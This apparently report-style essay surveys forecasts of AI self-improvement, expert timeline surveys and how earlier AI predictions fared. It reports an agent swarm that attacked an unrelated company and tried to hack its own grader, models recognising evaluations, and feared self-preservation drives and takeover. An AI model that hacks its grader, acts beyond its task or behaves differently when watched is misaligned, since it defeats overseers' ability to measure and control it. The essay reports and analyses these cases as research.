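Kokotajlo told the Senate there was about a 50 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, AI companies will have trained AI to do the whole research process, not just the coding. His estimate covers only that event, not the arrival of superintelligence or mass unemployment. It also doesn't show that he now expects strong AGI sooner than he did before, since he expects the automation of research to come first.

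Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is somewhat more confident. *When AI builds itself* contains no probability, but Mentat's short summary of it, *The lab that wants a brake*, puts Clark's estimate at around 60 percent for fully autonomous self-improvement before the end of 2028. If Clark means an AI that builds its successor without any human involvement, his event is at least as hard to achieve as Kokotajlo's.

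OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It met its research-intern goal, announced in autumn 2025, on schedule. That lends the 2028 date some credibility, although OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had been met. The company expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress from rising as fast as the number of experiments, and says it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away."

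Dario Amodei thinks AI is already speeding up its own development. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had improved at about the rate he expected. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement, although in June Anthropic had reserved that term for a fully autonomous version of the process. Readers who remember the June definition could easily think he was announcing a bigger change than he was.

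Amodei had a second reason for alarm. Earlier in the year, a swarm of about a thousand OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

- each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have;
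- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress;
- democratic governments seek a deal with authoritarian ones.

He wants companies to slow down without halting, and believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system might behave.

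### Why the change could come before the economy shows it

An AI company needs its managers' agreement and a great deal of computing power to automate its own research. Automating medicine or banking would also require the agreement of regulators, customers and thousands of other firms, so AI research could change long before everything else does.

Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the overall pace. This already happens on a small scale at the company, where engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The same would hold outside the company, where even a brilliant AI system couldn't bring forward an election date fixed by a constitution. Most people's lives might therefore change slowly even if research inside the company ran as fast as its computers allowed.

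*AI 2027* accepts much of the normal technology view. According to Asterisk, the magazine that published the joint article, *AI 2027* agrees that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. On this view, people move on to the next task as AI automates the last one, and industries hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems. Both camps therefore predict slow adoption today, so statistics on it can't settle which of them is right.

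The claim is hard to test. If the economy isn't supposed to show the change in advance, the evidence has to come from inside the companies, which decide what to release. Kokotajlo complained to the Senate that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue AI swarms, and had just six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

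People inside the companies may come to understand less of the research too. Kokotajlo quoted Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher, who said he barely looks at raw code anymore and struggles to engage deeply with the models' explanations. If AI also explained what its successors were doing, a company's leaders could wrongly believe they understood the process. Kokotajlo also expects behavioral tests to become less useful, because models increasingly recognize when someone is evaluating them.

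### Who gains from the claim

Many people who say that AI will soon improve itself own part of a company that sells it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public when it published its warning in June. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei set the pace of a race that Anthropic is winning. He notes that the company was also telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The forecast of self-improvement makes the product sound extraordinarily powerful, and a speed limit on the whole industry could protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect.

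Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of "regulatory capture," or shaping rules to suit itself. One reply is that some of the people giving the warning gave up the money they could earn at AI companies. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation. Kokotajlo still has a stake, since his organization would matter less if his forecasts looked foolish, but that is a much weaker motive than owning shares in a leading AI company.

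Another reply is that company leaders are asking for limits on themselves. By November, Anthropic had begun working with the outside evaluators it had promised, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had proposed laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The proposal is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation, because the limits would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Amodei calls a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. In June, Anthropic said only that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a company stopping alone would just hand the lead to someone else. That may be true, but a company that didn't want to stop would make the same argument.

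By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development. Kokotajlo suggested cutting that to about 10 percent and using the rest for safety research, useful products and lower prices. To test whether the companies are serious, he proposed checking whether their progress toward automated research visibly slows. At the end of September, he told the Senate that it hadn't slowed.

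The objection is a good reason to discount what a company reports about its own models, especially when the model does the grading. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the forecast itself. Narayanan, who doesn't share the companies' interest in the claim, now also considers AI self-improvement achievable in the lab, though he expects far less to follow from it.

### Where the two camps agree, and where they part

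In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. Two months later, they published the joint article with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then brought the five together and wrote the first draft.

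Both camps agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor would take such a development to mean that their view had failed or was no longer useful. Both camps thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they wouldn't be surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They expected that people would still be doing most jobs in early 2029 and that AI would be unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about science looks too cautious after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although a mathematician worked with Claude on that proof.

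The two camps also agree on much of policy. The Asterisk article says that alignment remains unsolved, that today's AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centers or nuclear weapons, and that independent auditors should examine leading models during and after training. Both camps want governments to hire people who understand the technology. Both also think it would be dangerous if a company kept a rapid rise in AI capabilities secret, though only one camp thinks such a rise is likely.

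Their disagreements are mostly about facts:

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company build strong AGI in the laboratory? | Yes, more likely than not within a decade | No; it needs feedback from use in the real world, which limits the pace |
| What happens once AI does all AI research? | Capabilities rise very fast | Other shortages, such as real-world data, hold progress back |
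| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that automated AI research is near | Little about whether AI can replace people in a job |
| When will AI stop failing at simple everyday tasks? | Plausibly within 5 years, probably within 10 | Much later; people will still be better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Can other safeguards contain AI if alignment fails? | For weaker systems, but probably not for superhuman ones | They will help manage the effects of AI in use |

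The second question may be the first to get an answer, because companies are trying to automate AI research now. It is also the question on which Narayanan and Kapoor have said most clearly what would count against their view. They don't expect recursive self-improvement (RSI) to produce superintelligence, because they think better technical design can't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. But they concede, in a remark quoted in a footnote to the joint article, that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved."

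## What surveys of experts show

Most experts who answer surveys don't fit neatly into either camp. The typical expert in the most detailed recent survey expects AI to matter about as much as electricity did. That expert also expects AGI around the middle of the century, roughly 20 years later than Kokotajlo does. But the dates experts give depend heavily on how the question is worded and who is asked. Two questions from one survey, sent to the same kind of people in the same month, produced answers 69 years apart.

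### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2022 round had 738 respondents. For the 2023 round, the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 answered.

In 2023, 1,714 experts estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone used the machines. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 10 percent probability in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047. The 50 percent date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in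 the 2022 survey, so the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT came out, put it 13 years earlier than the previous one.

Another 774 people instead estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which the survey called "full automation of labor." Their combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance only in 2116, down from 2164 in the survey a year earlier.

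These answers are hard to reconcile. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the date for jobs was more than 60 years later than the date for tasks in all three surveys, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out two differences in how the questions were set up. Before answering, people who got the jobs question had to give dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only the tasks question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

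The warm-up questions seem the more likely cause. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may base their estimate for full automation on that job, while the phrase "every task" could bring more ordinary work to mind. Worries about war or economic collapse might lead people to give a somewhat later date for jobs, but those worries would have to be very strong to add 69 years.

Even a seemingly technical change to the question made a large difference. Half the respondents estimated the year for a given probability, and the other half estimated the probability for a given year. The first method put a 50 percent chance of machines that could do every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

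The team also made a less direct estimate by asking researchers how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they entered it, then extrapolating. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for tasks and far from the 93 years for jobs. This gives the earlier date some support, although each estimate covers only one research area and ignores any acceleration.

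AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 the *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon." The 2023 answers are now mostly of historical interest because models have improved so much since then.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect more specific forecasts and to survey the same people repeatedly. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. On many questions, panelists give low, central and high forecasts, so the institute can separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement within the group.

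*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, including Narayanan, 2025) reports the first three waves of its survey. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. The public's median was 10 percent. The median expert also gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to prove in November 2026.

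The experts' forecasts varied very widely around those medians. A quarter of the experts put the chance of AI succeeding on a Millennium Prize Problem above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent. A quarter expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the 2040 sales revenue from newly approved American drugs, while another quarter expected them to bring in less than 10 percent.

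Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. If one expert's central forecast is 10 percent and another's is 30 percent, and each thinks their own figure could easily be off by 10 points, the gap between 10 and 30 is disagreement and the 10 points either way are uncertainty. Across all the questions that allowed such ranges, disagreement accounted for 51 percent of the total variation and uncertainty for 49 percent. If every expert adopted the same central forecast but remained as unsure as before, the standard deviation of the combined forecast would shrink by only about 30 percent, and officials would still have to plan for a wide range of outcomes.

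The experts' professions explain very little of the disagreement. The institute compared pairs of expert groups across its questions and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8 percent, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Economists on the panel gave much the same answers as computer scientists to the same questions, despite economists' reputation for skepticism about AI. The panel is less informative about views within the leading AI companies, because only 20 of its industry members worked at one of the five companies the institute counted as leading.

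Wave 4, which ran from late November to late December 2025, covered AI research. One question used a set of hard programming problems as an indicator of whether AI could help improve AI. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve just five, but it did so about five years ahead of the median forecast. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60 percent by 2030.

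In Wave 8, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' estimates of the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80 percent. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039 and three in four by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

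The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If that chance is included, the typical expert's odds of AGI would be about one in five by 2039 and would reach 50 percent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians of two separate answers don't combine exactly. A government that planned only for 2050 would ignore a substantial chance that AGI arrives more than a decade earlier.

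Panelists also forecast when AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks at that success rate at the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### The dispute over a "23 percent chance"

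LEAP's most disputed question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult new problems. In the "rapid" one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. The "moderate" scenario lies in between. The institute reported in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress.

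*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the survey's slow scenario required a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots in some homes could make coffee and load the dishwasher. People who expected AI to stall had no option that matched their view. The post also argued that presenting three ambitious scenarios might have raised respondents' idea of normal progress, an effect known as anchoring.

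One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that respondents had to pick the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that other LEAP questions allowed for a wider range of outcomes. Some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. This helps readers interpret a vote for "slow," but it doesn't rule out anchoring. To measure anchoring, the institute would have to split the panel in half at random and give each half a different version of the question. The author said LEAP was testing the effects of framing and would publish more about them.

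The other, more damaging objection was that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, which is a forecast of a vote, not a probability. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid would answer 25 percent for the rapid scenario, despite thinking it had no chance of happening. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

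The author defended the method on the grounds that when a question has no objective answer, the institute can still score and reward predictions of the panel's later judgment. But by early December 2025 the institute had changed its wording. It now reports that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say progress was rapid. Copies with the old wording still circulate, and their "23 percent chance" wrongly presents this share as a probability. The AGI question in Wave 8 also relies on the panel's later judgment, but it avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that more than half will agree.

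After Wave 5, the institute wrote in its summary that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on a test called ForecastBench by 2028. Good Judgment, a human forecasting company, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report "tells a very different story from the summary." Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how human forecasters compare with AI, but its complaint is another reason to check the original question before relying on a headline number.

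### How the answer changes with the guest list

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed its attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers made public. They gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance that someone would have developed AGI, meaning AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median was 2033, with the middle half of the answers between 2031 and 2036 and the full range from 2027 to 2045. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, with answers from 5 to 95 percent.

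Definitions probably don't explain most of the 17-year gap between these leaders and LEAP's experts. LEAP's standard is stricter in one way, since AI has to beat very good professionals in every office occupation. But the summit's standard includes physical jobs, and several attendees said they would have given earlier dates if physical jobs had been excluded. The guest list probably matters more. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to make AI safety their career, and one critic complained that the organizers had chosen guests partly for their outlook and had circulated memos arguing for some of the views they then surveyed. Even in this group, about a quarter gave dates after 2035.

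Another self-selected group gave an even earlier date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the project's 2025 forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task.

| Who answered | What must exist | Date for a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
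| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that can do every job better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI that beats very good professionals at nearly all office work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | AI that can do more than 90 percent of 2025 jobs | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project participants, 2025 | AI that is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |

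Foreign policy specialists are more concerned with who will control AI. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports 362 responses collected between April and June for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization. The survey asked how concentrated the ability to build the most advanced AI would be in 2035, rather than when AGI would arrive. Respondents answered on a slider that ran from two or three organizations or countries to dozens. Forty-six percent leaned toward concentration and 54 percent toward diffusion. Only 10 percent chose a position near the middle, so an average would represent few respondents' views.

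That split partly reflects the respondents' ages. Of those who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or older. Only 32 percent of that group expected concentration, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49, so a younger sample might well have produced a majority for concentration. Respondents agreed much more about government. More than 80 percent thought countries were unlikely to settle on coherent common rules, and only 5 percent believed domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. But 84 percent of respondents lived in North America, so the survey provides little evidence of what people in Beijing or Brussels expect.

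### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

If experts disagree because some of them have never encountered the main arguments about safety, better explanations could bring their views closer together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, tested this explanation by emailing a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several technical terms, including "instrumental convergence," the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

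The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge. The first group knew fewer of the AI safety terms and wanted AGI sooner. Still, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

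Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. The survey doesn't show that this would change anyone's mind, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample, about ten people in all, came from a single AI safety fellowship. They may have applied because they were worried and then learned the terms there. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a skeptic could use the same data to argue that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

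The figures are also inconsistent. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. But in its table, 63 percent had never heard of it or had "only heard of" it, so at least the remaining 37 percent knew the term. The gap in knowledge is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### A very large effect without an explosion

Many respondents expect AI to transform society over decades without a sudden takeoff. LEAP's clearest evidence for this comes from a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture is at level 9 (a technology of the millennium), and changes as large as the rise of humans are at level 10.

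In spring 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, a 24 percent chance of reaching level 9 and an 11 percent chance of reaching level 10. Among experts who had also answered in summer 2025, the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. Superforecasters moved further than experts, from most often choosing level 7 in 2025 to most often choosing level 8 in 2026. About half of the experts chose the middle position themselves, so it is not just a product of averaging opposing views.

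AI Impacts asked more directly about an intelligence explosion. Respondents rated the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Yet the median chance that technology would accelerate dramatically once machines could do every task was only 20 percent within two years, rising to 80 percent within 30 years. The median chance of AI vastly better than people at every profession was 10 percent within two years of that point and 60 percent within 30. The typical researcher therefore took Good's argument seriously but expected its consequences to take decades.

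LEAP's forecasters are similarly restrained about growth, even when they have to assume fast technical progress. In Wave 10, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, they forecast what would happen if AI progress by 2030 matched the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports that, under this assumption, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, compared with about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. At 5 percent growth, an economy doubles in about 14 years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but China has grown faster for long periods. The median expert also gave a one in ten chance that growth would reach at least 10 percent.

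People who hold the middle position accept Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity but don't share their confidence that ordinary safeguards will be enough. In Wave 9, from May 19 to June 10, panelists estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert estimate was 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The median estimate was 62 percent for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Someone can therefore doubt that an explosion is coming and still want governments to prepare for disasters.

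### Who answers, and whether they can forecast

Only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond, which would inflate the estimates of risk. AI Impacts reasonably replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," and that about 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else, a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe.

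That helps less with the dates. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since optimism may be why they joined it. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, because the invitations go only to people who already work in AI. LEAP includes other professions, but the institute picked its experts for their prominence and likely influence on policymakers, so they aren't a random sample either.

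Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The LEAP author who replied to the forum post considers this a problem particular to very unlikely events, which is a fair defense of the panel's other forecasts. The effect of wording is also a reason not to base policy on the exact size of a small extinction estimate.

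AI experts aren't necessarily good at forecasting AI, and AI Impacts sees little reason to think its respondents' forecasts are highly reliable. Superforecasters have a track record, but mostly on geopolitical questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that they did about as well as subject experts on 38 short-range questions about AI and other global risks. Short-range accuracy also may not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to run LEAP through 2028, which will show which panelists are good at predicting the next year or two, but nobody can score their forecasts for 2050 until much later.

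## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many shorter-term forecasts about AI can now be checked. Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve at tests and mathematics, and superforecasters underestimated it more than AI specialists did. Most forecasts of sudden change in jobs and transport predicted it too early, but AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone predicted.

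### Scoring a single forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, but 0.30 for saying zero.

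In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 percent, and experts in the field 8.6 percent. On this question, the superforecasters' Brier score is therefore (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is about 0.84.

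Both did far worse than a coin toss would have. But an event with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about one time in 43, so one miss doesn't show that someone is a bad forecaster.

### Tests and mathematics

Participants in the tournament also forecast results on three tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result, with a Brier score that treats each result as a yes-or-no event.

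| Result | Superforecasters | Score | Experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

The same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so the four results are closer to one big surprise than to four. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. Because they were related, they are only limited evidence that specialists forecast AI better than superforecasters do. Across all 38 settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

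Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

Forecasters had underestimated progress on AI tests before. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a prize contest for predicting AI test scores. The combined forecast for MATH in June 2022 was about 13 percent, but the best model reached 50 percent. On MMLU, the forecast was 57 percent and the result was 68 percent. But forecasters slightly overestimated how well image recognition would resist deliberate tampering.

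In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, reviewed their answers after ChatGPT came out and judged them "just right" overall. By then, AI could write a high school essay but couldn't fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds.

By 2025, people who followed AI closely had become good at predicting test scores a year ahead. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for that year from 421 people. Most of them worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs (88 percent forecast, 81 percent actual), and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test (62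 percent forecast, 82 percent actual).

The broader LEAP panel did worse. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, graded its forecasts and others in October. He joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI reached 94 percent by September 2026.

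Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. AI had started improving faster in 2024, but he assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about gains in percentage points. If scores double at regular intervals, a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so someone who sees the first as tiny will underestimate what comes next.

The mathematics results of autumn 2026 were a bigger surprise. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed its panel in August and September 2025 and reported a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, about a year later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The 60 percent forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But the panel's forecast for 2030, which the news site Aigazine gives as 20 percent, scores 0.64,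 and Todd's own forecast of a 7 percent chance by December 2027 scores 0.86. The experts were right that AI would probably solve one, but very few expected it so soon.

Other groups expected it to take longer. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), the median was December 2035, though only 17 people answered. The Metaculus question required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Claude's work with a mathematician on the Riemann hypothesis may not meet those requirements.

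Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research also look too low, though less clearly so. This autumn METR estimated that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup from AI of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If AI caused at least half of a doubling, it sped up progress by at least 1.5 times, well above Greenblatt's range. But at the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives at least 1.15 times, so Greenblatt could still be right.

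### Code, jobs and cars

Forecasters have tended to overestimate AI's effects outside the laboratory. Open Philanthropy analyzed a Metaculus AI tournament that offered prize money and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most confident public forecasts about AI. By September 2026, five had been settled, and only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The table includes three of the four that failed, along with forecasts about self-driving cars and office jobs.

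| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer: "People should stop training radiologists now" | 2016 | 2021 | Hospitals still train and employ radiologists |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla: "over a million robotaxis on the road" | April 2019 | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in one city in June 2025 |
| Sam Altman: AI agents may "join the workforce" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Coding agents spread quickly; general-purpose agents struggled to find users |
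| Dario Amodei: "AI is writing 90% of the code" | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed, probably even within Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | May 2025 | 2026 to 2030 | Open; no large effect on employment so far |

Amodei's forecast about code shows how much the assessment of a forecast depends on its wording. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, and perhaps "essentially all of the code" in twelve. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took this to mean all code, whoever produces it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* counted only Anthropic's code, a more generous standard, and still concluded about seven months after the forecast that it had probably failed.

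In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's figure for May was "more than 80 percent," so either Cherny exaggerated or the two figures measure different things. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after Amodei's forecast by a blogger who had expected to laugh at it, concluded that the forecast was wrong mainly because it was too simple.

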